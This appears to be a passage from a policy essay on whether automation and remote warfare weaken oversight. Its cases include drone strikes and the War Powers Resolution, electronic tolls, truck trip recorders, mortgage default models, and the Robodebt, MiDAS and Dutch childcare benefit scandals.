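Other researchers have tested the reverse case, in which the public bears more of the costs. In a survey experiment for *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky described a possible war to Americans and varied whether the military would rely on volunteers or conscripts. Conscription reduced support in several different settings, although a draft could plausibly have increased it by signalling that the war was important. Self-interest accounted for the effect, as it appeared to do for the legislators who changed their votes once their sons were too old to serve.

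Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps ran similar experiments on financial costs in *Borrowing Support for War* (2017). In the United States and the United Kingdom, they varied whether the government would pay for a war by raising taxes or by borrowing. People supported the war less when taxes would pay for it. The difference held for supporters of different parties and for different kinds of war. This supports Kant's worry that credit makes war easy.

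The problem that McDonald and Walsh identified may affect these experiments too. People told that the government will draft soldiers may expect a long and bloody war, and people told of a special tax may expect an unusually expensive one. The draft result is more convincing than the tax result because it agrees with the evidence from real votes in Congress.

A draft reduces support for war, while replacing troops with drones seems to increase it only slightly or not at all. The difference may depend on who bore the risk to begin with. Fewer than one American in 200 serves on active duty, so replacing a volunteer with a drone removes a danger that most respondents and their families never faced, whereas a draft would expose many of them to a new one. On this reading, the public lost most of its personal stake in war when conscription ended, and drones have removed only what remained. That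 remainder still matters, because people can care about soldiers they have never met, and deaths among volunteers have reduced support for Western governments by more than many scholars expected.

### A law that depends on danger to soldiers

The United States stopped drafting people in 1973. In November of that year, Congress overrode President Nixon's veto and enacted the War Powers Resolution. The resolution requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days of the report unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised it.

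The clock matters because under it, a war has to stop unless a majority in each chamber of Congress votes to continue it. Without the clock, members who want to stop a war have to pass a law that the president will probably veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president with 34 loyal senators can continue the war. Section 5(c) of the resolution also let both chambers order a withdrawal by simple majority, without the president's signature. But the Supreme Court ruled against measures of this kind in 1983, and according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, lawyers now widely regard section 5(c) as unconstitutional.

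The resolution's limits therefore depend on the meaning of "hostilities", which Congress didn't define. The House committee that drafted the resolution chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was broader, and said that it covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired a shot. Two years later, the State Department proposed a narrower definition, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy forces and so excluded attacks on enemies who couldn't shoot back.

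In 2011, American forces joined a NATO air campaign in Libya that went on for more than 60 days without authorisation from Congress. Against the advice of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, President Obama's administration decided that the campaign did not amount to hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. It argued that the United States was only supporting its allies, that American forces had little exposure to harm, that the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and that the military means were limited, partly to strikes by Predator drones. The second and third arguments both relied on the absence of American ground troops. Members of both parties objected. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved text stating that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities, and the Speaker of the House, John Boehner, warned the president that he would be violating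 the resolution. The campaign continued until the Libyan government had fallen.

President Trump's administration took the argument further in 2025. On 2 September it began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that it accused of carrying drugs. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the 60 days were due to expire on 3 November. By 2 November, 15 strikes had killed 65 people. According to press reports, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel then told a group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that the resolution applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone on the boats to threaten the Americans.

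In 2011, danger to American forces had been one consideration among several, but now it was apparently the only one. Under this reasoning, a legal limit on war ceases to apply as machines take over the soldiers' risks, however many people the strikes kill. Lawmakers had written the clock to protect Congress's power to decide on war, and a president could now avoid the clock by choosing weapons that keep American forces out of danger.

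The legal reply is strong. Besides the committee's broad definition, Just Security points out that Congress passed the resolution soon after fighting Nixon over the bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to exclude air strikes. That precedent is imperfect because the bombers over Cambodia had crews who could be shot down. Later cases are closer to the boat strikes. Clinton reported cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan under the resolution in 1998, Obama reported strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump himself reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, all with little or no danger to American forces. The administration also maintained that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with the smugglers. It makes little sense to claim an armed conflict while denying hostilities, since Congress chose "hostilities" as the broader term.

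FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, adds that Congress has since used "hostilities" in the broad sense. In 2019 it passed a resolution that counted refuelling other countries' aircraft for the war in Yemen as hostilities, and in 2020 one that counted the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both. Those vetoes show why the clock matters, since a majority of Congress voted against the president each time and still could not make him stop.

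### Soldiers at risk in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war was fought largely from the air, but this time American personnel were in danger, because they were spread across the Middle East within range of Iran's missiles and drones (ABC7, *16 US service members have died in the Iran war*, 2026). By the end of October, 23 had died, 11 of them from enemy fire, which had also wounded another 865 (Frank, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, 2026). If danger to troops makes legislators more careful, Congress should have restrained this war better than it restrained the boat strikes.

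Congress certainly paid the Iran war more attention, voting on it 21 times by 19 November, including 15 times in the Senate (Xinhua, *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war*, 2026). On 23 June, at its tenth attempt, the Senate joined the House in directing the president to withdraw American forces from the fighting. It was the first time both chambers had done so under the 1973 War Powers Resolution (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026).

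| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Passed, after the House earlier in the month |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | Failed |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Failed, after the House passed it in September |

The June vote had no practical effect. It used the shortcut that the Supreme Court had undermined, and the White House replied that the measure had no legal force and had passed only because two Republicans were absent. One legal scholar told Zengerle that the executive branch would probably ignore the resolution and that it was unclear who could sue to enforce it.

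With Americans dying, the administration could not argue that nobody was at risk, and instead argued that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, less than six weeks into the war. The fighting resumed in July, and Trump informed Congress that he had restarted the war, according to CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026). Sixty days from a July notice would have ended in September, but the Senate was still voting in November on whether to order the forces out. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) records that this last attempt used the June shortcut again, so the president might well have ignored it had it passed. By the end of 2026, the 60-day limit had done little to stop a president unwilling to apply it, whether or not American soldiers were in danger.

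Growing casualties didn't noticeably change votes either. The Pentagon attributes 15 deaths and 417 wounded to the first phase of the war, and by late October the totals had reached 23 and 865. Over roughly the same period, the number of senators voting to end the war went from 50 to 47, 49 and then 48. Voting to end it was also easier in June, because the ceasefire was holding. In July, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said that Republicans who voted for withdrawal would be voting to "cut and run". Once soldiers are under fire, legislators may hesitate to vote for anything that looks like retreat, so the risk to soldiers can prolong a war as well as restrain it.

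The House was also inconsistent. ABC7's *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026) reported that on 22 July the House voted 216 to 214 to adopt a $95 billion budget proposal, partly to pay for the war. The next day it voted to end the war.

Exposure can influence legislators only if they and their voters know about it. In April, *Casualty Cover-Up* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had been giving out old statements that undercounted the dead and wounded. But the public also felt the war through the price of oil, which had risen above $100 a barrel by July. More expensive fuel takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, the reverse of the tax system that makes war cheap for the median voter in Caverley's theory. In June, only one American in four thought the war had been worth its costs. This fits his theory, although voters may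 also have disliked the war for other reasons, such as doubting that the truce would last.

Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections on 3 November, and many observers thought the war had contributed. About two weeks later, the Senate voted again on withdrawal. Only three Republicans supported it, down from four in September, when CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) reported a gain of one. The losses hadn't changed the party's position. The elections may still have an effect when the new Congress meets in January 2027, by replacing legislators rather than persuading them. Even then, opponents of the war would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

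The Senate had also voted on the boat strikes, in October 2025, when no American was in danger. A measure to stop them failed 48 to 51, the same margin by which the Senate refused to stop the Iran war 13 months later. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two conflicts differed in much more than the risk to Americans. But nearly every senator voted with their party both times, and the deaths of 23 Americans did little to change that.

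## Did earlier automation weaken oversight or replace it?

Automation can weaken oversight only if feeling the harm was making someone more careful in the first place, which may not have been true of the Senate's votes on war. It was probably true of three jobs that machines and software took over between the 1980s and the 2000s: collecting road tolls, checking how truck drivers treat their trucks, and judging who will repay a mortgage. Tolls rose after drivers stopped paying by hand. Truck drivers who didn't own their trucks, by contrast, drove more carefully once machines checked on them. Mortgage lenders seemed to have an equally good replacement in the credit score, until borrowers defaulted in far greater numbers than the models had predicted.

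### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

A driver who pays a toll in cash has to find out how much it is. An electronic system, such as E-ZPass in the north-eastern United States, deducts the toll as the car passes through, so the driver still pays but no longer needs to know the amount.

The worry that people won't resist a tax they don't notice goes back at least to John Stuart Mill in 1848. The economist Milton Friedman encouraged the American government to withhold income tax from wages during the Second World War, and later regretted it because he thought the less visible tax had helped government grow. Comparing governments couldn't show whether less visible taxes cause government to grow, since voters who want a large government may also choose taxes that are easy to overlook.

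Tolls offered a better test because different roads, bridges and tunnels switched to electronic collection at different times. Finkelstein's *E-ZTAX* (2009) compiled toll histories for 123 American facilities, covering an average of 50 years each. By 2005, 87 of them had switched.

She also checked that drivers lost track of what they paid, by surveying 214 people who had driven on the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show in May 2007. Of those who paid electronically, 62 per cent said they didn't know the toll and would guess only when pressed, compared with 2 per cent of those who paid cash. The toll given was wrong for 85 per cent of electronic payers and 31 per cent of cash payers. Visitors to an antiques show may not use the road often, but the gap was similar among regular users of the Hudson River crossings, where 83 per cent of electronic payers and 40 per cent of cash payers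 got the toll wrong.

Once a facility had electronic collection, its toll rose by about 1.5 percentage points more each year than it otherwise would have, a large difference given that tolls rose by an average of only 2 per cent a year. Drivers adopted the technology gradually, and after about 14 years they paid about 60 per cent of tolls electronically. Finkelstein estimates that by then tolls were 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would have been under manual collection. Cash tolls rose too, presumably because charging electronic users more than cash users would have discouraged people from switching.

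Drivers also became less responsive to tolls. Before electronic collection, a 10 per cent increase in the toll reduced traffic by only about 0.6 per cent. Each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of tolls paid electronically then reduced this response by about a tenth of its original size.

Under manual collection, toll increases were about 75 per cent smaller in years when a state elected its governor or legislature, but Finkelstein found no sign that authorities using electronic collection held back in election years. Drivers were paying more, but fewer of them noticed, so q fell in the rule B > sC + qK.

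The election result is also hard to explain any other way. Electronic collection saves wages and spares drivers from queuing, and an authority might install it as part of a larger building project that needs money, but none of these would make authorities less wary of elections. When Finkelstein added the dates of construction projects for 115 of the facilities, her estimate didn't change.

She didn't assume that tolls would rise, because theory alone doesn't predict the direction. In her model, a driver perceives the toll as δ₀ + δ₁τ, where τ is the actual toll. A driver who perceives it correctly has a δ₀ of 0 and a δ₁ of 1. Paying electronically lowers δ₁, so the driver notices less of any increase, but δ₀ may rise or fall. The table shows what could happen when a toll rises by 10 per cent, from $2.00 to $2.20. The numbers are illustrative and exclude fuel and other trip costs.

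| Driver | δ₀ | δ₁ | Perceived toll before | Perceived toll after | Perceived increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the toll | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $2.20 | 10% |
| Overestimates it | $1.50 | 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.60 | 4% |
| Underestimates it | −$0.80 | 0.9 | $1.00 | $1.18 | 18% |

Drivers who underestimate a toll may react more sharply to an increase than drivers who know the price, which would give the authority a reason to keep the toll down. In the surveys, however, people who paid electronically tended to overestimate the toll, which fits the weaker response that Finkelstein found. The political effect is even harder to predict because people's beliefs about the toll may differ between when they drive and when they vote.

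A higher toll isn't necessarily worse, either. If the authority wants revenue, a toll that drivers barely notice raises money while keeping fewer of them off the road. If it wants to reduce congestion, it may have to charge more to have the same effect on drivers who notice the toll less. Much depends on whether the authorities spent the extra money on better roads or on themselves, and Finkelstein couldn't get enough data to tell. The election results do suggest that authorities raised tolls partly because they could avoid angering voters, and not only because they had a new view of what the toll should be.

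Electronic systems record every payment exactly, so the information drivers lost was still available. Some authorities sent drivers a monthly statement automatically, while others made them ask for one and sometimes pay for it. Tolls didn't rise noticeably less where statements came automatically, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference.

It is still unclear whether Friedman was right about withholding. Libor Dusek studied American states that introduced it, but Finkelstein notes that they seem to have done so when demand for bigger government was already growing. The toll results may not apply to income tax, because it takes a much larger share of a household's budget. People who lose track of a tax that size may have to cut back sharply on other things, and she cautions that hiding it could even lower the tax rate.

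### Trucks that record how people drive them

Truck drivers can damage a truck without their employer finding out. A driver may drive fast and then take a long break, which wears out the truck more than a steady pace does but delivers the load at the same time. Longer trips give drivers more opportunity to do this. Employers traditionally knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time.

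One remedy was to use drivers who owned their trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2004) explain in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* that these drivers lose money when they drive their trucks badly, which puts them in much the same position as Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, who keeps whatever is left over. But Baker and Hubbard add that ownership also gives the driver the final say over where the truck goes. Dispatchers try to find each truck a load for the return trip, often while it is still on its way out. A driver who owns the truck can refuse that load, or look for a better one and use it to bargain. Companies that relied on ownership to get careful driving therefore had more trouble planning their schedules.

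On-board computers gave them an alternative. A trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, logged a truck's speed, acceleration, braking, fuel use and engine performance. The driver handed over the data after returning to base. More expensive systems also reported the truck's location and let dispatchers exchange messages with drivers.

If the recorders could show how people drove, companies would have less need for drivers who owned their trucks, especially on long hauls. Baker and Hubbard tested this with government surveys of about 19,000 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had computers, and 35,000 in 1992. The share of trucks owned by their drivers fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent between the surveys. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, it fell from 21.1 to 13.9 per cent.

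Many other things could have reduced ownership in those years. Baker and Hubbard therefore sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California, and compared groups where many trucks got computers with groups where few did. Ownership fell most where adoption was highest, and the relationship was strongest on long hauls. They estimate that the computers account for a quarter to a half of the overall fall.

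That estimate depends on the method. A simpler calculation using all 3,676 groups gave only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. Baker and Hubbard put more trust in the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years, because in nearly half of all the groups no driver owned a truck in either year, so ownership couldn't fall.

They also looked for signs that the recorders changed how people drove. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders got more miles per gallon than trucks without them, by 0.29 for company drivers and 0.13 for drivers who owned the truck. Recorders help mechanics maintain the engine, which should benefit both kinds of truck equally, so the extra 0.16 miles per gallon for company drivers is probably due to better driving. That difference saved about $620 a year on a truck that covered 100,000 miles, more than the recorder cost. This evidence is weaker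 than the evidence on ownership, because the difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level and doesn't appear for the more expensive systems.

A recorder could stand in for a driver's ownership of the truck. Hard driving wears out a truck through speed and sudden acceleration, and the recorder logged both, so a driver would have found it hard to mistreat the engine and still return with a good record. The log went to the company, which owned the truck, would pay for the damage and could discipline the driver. Somebody still bore the cost of bad driving, but that could now be the company instead of the driver.

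The technology was much less useful to drivers who owned their trucks. In 1992, among trucks that worked more than 500 miles from base, about 35 per cent of those driven by company drivers had a computer, compared with 10 per cent of those driven by their owners.

### Loans that lenders didn't keep

A lender that keeps a mortgage on its books loses money if the borrower defaults. From the late 1990s, American lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors through securitisation, which pools many loans and sells claims on the payments. Subprime mortgages go mostly to borrowers with weak credit, and lenders securitised about 30 per cent of new ones in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006. Investors could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months, so the lender lost little if the borrower defaulted later.

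Investors couldn't interview the borrowers, so they relied on statistical models that predict defaults from recorded facts such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. This looks much like the arrangement in trucking. The person making the decision no longer bore the cost, but somebody who did received a detailed record.

The models were trained on data from when lenders kept more of their loans and used information that they didn't record. A loan officer might learn, for example, that a borrower was about to lose a job or that an appraiser had inflated the value of a house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that selling loans removed lenders' reason to gather such information, because gathering it takes time and investors won't pay for information they can't verify.

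Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, and 20 of them would default. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns away 15 of those 20. It makes 85 loans, of which 5 default, or about 6 per cent. A model trained on these loans will predict a 6 per cent default rate for anyone with that score. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and lends to all 100, so the same score, though as accurate as before, now goes with a default rate of 20 per cent. This is an example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that statistical relationships can break down when people's incentives change.

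Interest rates on subprime loans changed as this account predicts. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates, so lenders must have relied mostly on other things. By 2006 they explained almost 50 per cent. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, particularly at low scores, where extra information about a borrower is most useful. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude that lenders came to base rates only on what they reported to investors, ignoring other information relevant to credit.

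Rajan and colleagues then built a default model from loans made between 1997 and 2000, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few in every year from 2001 to 2006. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6 per cent would default within two years, but 13.9 per cent did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. From 2003 they were also larger for borrowers who supplied little documentation of their income and assets. But when the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before lenders were selling most of their loans, the errors averaged roughly zero.

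Falling house prices also caused many defaults. To account for this, Rajan and colleagues gave the model each state's house price changes over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. They also updated it each year with the latest loans. For loans made in 2006, adding future house prices reduced the average error from 15.1 to 6.1 percentage points. House prices therefore explain much of the failure, but a substantial error remains.

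Nobody can directly observe what loan officers stopped asking, so the researchers had to infer it from what the recorded information could not explain. Other changes could produce similar patterns. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Both standard statistical models and machine-learning methods were often very inaccurate, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to later events that trigger default. Such models can evidently fail without any change in lenders' incentives, so some of the errors before 2007 may also have had other causes.

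Lenders may have come to depend on credit scores for reasons besides selling loans. Bhide (2014), in *Formulaic Transparency*, argues that American rules on housing finance, fair lending and credit reporting also encouraged this dependence. Lenders can't control the scores but can disclose them to investors, which makes loans easier to sell. The scores also leave out important information, so lenders make more mistakes.

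### The dispute over a score of 620

A more direct test would compare similar borrowers whose loans differed only in how easily the lender could sell them. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, thought they had found such a comparison. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with credit scores below 620. Investors in subprime loans adopted the same cutoff. A loan to a borrower with a score of 621 was therefore easier to sell than a loan to a borrower with a score of 619, although the two borrowers were almost equally likely to repay.

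Keys and colleagues studied more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006 and found about twice as many securitised low-documentation loans just above the cutoff as just below it. Borrowers just above the cutoff had a default rate 10 to 25 per cent higher than those just below it, although they should have defaulted slightly less often. The difference was between half a percentage point and one point, on an average default rate of 5 per cent. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

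Bubb and Kaufman (2011) offer another explanation in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had required lenders to use the 620 cutoff when screening borrowers, and it had also spread through widely used lending software. If lenders routinely examined anyone below 620 more closely, those borrowers would default less often whether or not the lender sold the loan. The original study had counted the loans that lenders sold, but a lender's incentive depends on the share it sells. A lender that makes more loans above 620 will sell more of them even if it sells the same share.

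Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in defaults at cutoff scores without a matching jump in the share of loans sold. They found this among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed, and among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They also cite one lender whose share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points at a score of 620, from over 90 per cent, while its default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 per cent. Such a small change in the chance of a sale seems unlikely to have nearly doubled defaults.

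*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a later study that included loans banks had kept, again found that securitisation affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans. It measured the share of loans sold and how long lenders waited to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman's objection is still serious, because if lenders had their own reasons to treat 620 as a cutoff, the jump in defaults there can't isolate the effect of selling loans. The objection weakens the evidence from interest rates much less, because that evidence doesn't depend on any cutoff. Lenders probably neglected information that investors couldn't see, but it is much less certain how many defaults this caused.

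### When measurement can stand in for felt cost

Tolls, trucks and loans all came with detailed and mostly accurate records. They differed in what the records covered and who used them.

| Case | What the record contained | Who could have acted on it | What the record missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolls | Every payment | Drivers, few of whom followed it | Almost nothing about the cost to drivers |
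| Trucks | Speed, acceleration, braking, fuel use | The company that owned the truck | Little of what wears out a truck |
| Loans | Credit score, loan-to-value ratio, other loan terms | Investors who bore the losses | Job prospects, inflated valuations |

These cases suggest that measurement can replace overseers' own experience of the harm if it captures the harm itself, if someone with a stake in the harm reads the results, and if the measured party can't shift the harm to something unmeasured. Three cases are too few to test these conditions separately, and other cases might suggest different ones.

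An indirect measure of harm can be good enough, but only if the people it is supposed to check can't control what makes it accurate. The trip recorder logs how people drive and not how much the truck wears out, so a literal requirement to measure the harm itself would rule it out. But the link between hard driving and wear is mechanical, and drivers can't change it once they know about the recorder. How well a credit score predicted default depended partly on how carefully lenders screened people with that score, and lenders could stop screening. Investors could also measure defaults directly, but many took a year or more to appear, and by then the lender had sold the loan and made others like it.

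Electronic tolls met this requirement easily. The record showed the exact toll, and the authority had no obvious way to hide an increase from anyone who looked. But each driver had only a small sum at stake and one vote among many, so even a driver who read every statement had little reason to campaign against the toll. A trucking company, by contrast, kept all the money it saved by preventing damage to its own trucks. The reader's stake has to be large enough to justify the effort of reading the record and acting on it. Mortgage investors had large stakes and watched credit scores closely, but that didn't help them with information that lenders had never collected.

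A fuller record leaves less room to shift the harm. Among borrowers who had documented both their income and their assets, Keys and colleagues found that the number of loans sold doubled at a credit score of 600 but defaults didn't jump, perhaps because the documents already contained most of what a careful loan officer would have discovered. Rajan and colleagues' models also had smaller errors on fully documented loans from 2003 onwards. Investors could have protected themselves by insisting on full documentation. Instead, low-documentation loans grew from about a quarter of the securitised subprime loans in Rajan and colleagues' data in 1997 to about 45 per cent in 2006.

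## Do complaints still correct mistakes when machines decide?

Mortgage investors relied on records that omitted whatever lenders had stopped asking. People affected by a decision often know what its record leaves out, and they can complain. Someone who receives a demand for money they don't owe has good reason to object, whether an official or a computer sent it. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on such complaints, should therefore keep working under automation as long as the complaints reach somebody who can change the system.

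An Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt ran for more than four years despite loud public complaints. Between 2015 and 2019, it wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations for preventing a repeat. A summary of its report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers the scheme from first proposal to end.

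### A year's income divided into fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what employers had paid over a longer period, usually a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared those records with what recipients had reported. When the two differed and the recipient didn't supply pay records, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the year. As Austaxpolicy explains, this assumes people have stable earnings all year. The assumption is especially wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

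Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while claiming. Averaging their annual earnings of $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the apparent overpayment is $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

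Officials had seldom averaged incomes before, and had usually done so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. In 2014 the department tested the method and found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that year that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

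Neither finding stopped the proposal, which promised savings that ministers badly wanted. The version that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The commission concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that the minister, Scott Morrison, had let Cabinet be misled, because he had been told in an earlier briefing that the plan needed new legislation and didn't ask why that advice had disappeared.

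In July 2015, staff began manually raising debts based on averaged income. A year later, an online system took over. The government expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion.

### Who felt the harm and who reported it

Many recipients were ill, in debt or in some other crisis when the letters came. Some went without food to repay money they didn't owe, and some died by suicide. The department told people to explain a discrepancy, but many couldn't work out what it wanted or how it had reached its figure. In a trial before the online system started, about 60 per cent of recipients never responded, far more than the budget allowed for. Under the scheme's rules, when people didn't respond, the department calculated a debt by averaging their income.

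Enough people did respond to make the problem obvious. By January 2017 complaints had strained the department's complaint system, newspapers were covering the story daily, and welfare groups had identified averaging as the fault. People had noticed the harm, traced it to a decision and reported it, so the first three links in the feedback channel worked.

Front-line staff also reported the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk and two directors in 2016 that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor replied that Campbell was "being misled". The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor had told her.

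The department also hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to examine the scheme. According to the commission, their report was critical, and when it was nearly complete, Campbell decided that the department shouldn't receive it.

Complaining also became riskier. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, used the media to counter-attack, and the government publicly singled out individual recipients who had complained. The commission called his use of recipients' information an abuse of power. This kind of response reduces q in the rule B > sC + qK, since others who see it may decide to pay and keep quiet.

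### Rulings that applied to one person at a time

Recipients who persisted could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

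The department didn't appeal, and one of its lawyers recorded that it had no grounds to. It recalculated that person's debt but kept using averaging to calculate everybody else's. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of appeals, later told the commission that she had never read the ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

Not appealing benefited the department because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, whereas an appeal would have led to a decision the public could read. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department didn't appeal the similar rulings that followed Carney's either. Some tribunal members didn't adopt Carney's reasoning, and the department used this disagreement to argue that it could disregard the rulings it had lost. It also didn't tell other members about those rulings or that it hadn't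 appealed them, and some might have decided differently if they had known.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They then supplied it alongside newer advice that reached the opposite conclusion, and claimed that the scheme had been adjusted to meet the original concerns. The Ombudsman's report relied on their assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited the report to defend the scheme for the next two years. In 2019 the new head of the Department of Human Services, Renée Leon, persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report.

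### What finally stopped it

In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a judge could have publicly ruled on averaging. Five days later the department recalculated the debt. The commission found that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling, and the government tried the same approach when a second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. Paying complainants or forgiving their debts can end a complaint without fixing its cause, and most complainants will reasonably accept.

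But the lawsuits obliged the department to ask independent lawyers whether it would win. Government solicitors advised in March that Masterton had good prospects. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, confirmed that averaging was unlawful, but that opinion did not reach the minister until 29 October. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. On 27 November, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

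The commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind, including legal costs but not compensation or refunds. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

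The process therefore failed at the last link, where a reported harm should begin to hurt whoever can end it. Losing at the tribunal cost the department one debt. Ending the scheme would have cost it billions in promised savings and raised questions about who had ignored the lawyers. With B that large and K that small, an overseer could know about the harm and still leave the scheme alone. A class action changed that balance by combining thousands of small losses, but taxpayers paid for it. A later inquiry found, years after the decisions, that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

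Automation was only part of the cause. The commission thought that removing people from the process at the outset was a key factor in the harm, and the online system allowed more debts than staff could have raised by checking each case. But officials designed the method and hid the legal advice. In February 2017 the government restored a manual step before any averaged calculation, yet the department still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts it calculated from mid-2017 onwards.

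The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, including proposals to publish significant tribunal decisions and alert senior officials to them. It rejected the report's closing proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When the system found a discrepancy in a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and treated no reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had gone back to work. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over a longer period than the relevant one.

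The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement, and 93 per cent were wrong. It stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, a few months after claimants and their union sued in federal court. Complaints failed at an earlier stage than in Australia, because many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds or wages, after the appeal deadline had passed.

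In the Netherlands, parents ordered to repay childcare benefits appealed, but the courts sided with the government. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefits over small errors, such as a missing signature or a childcare fee that the parents had paid only in part. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Software helped choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that it gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality, and that the officials who checked those cases couldn't see why the software had picked them.

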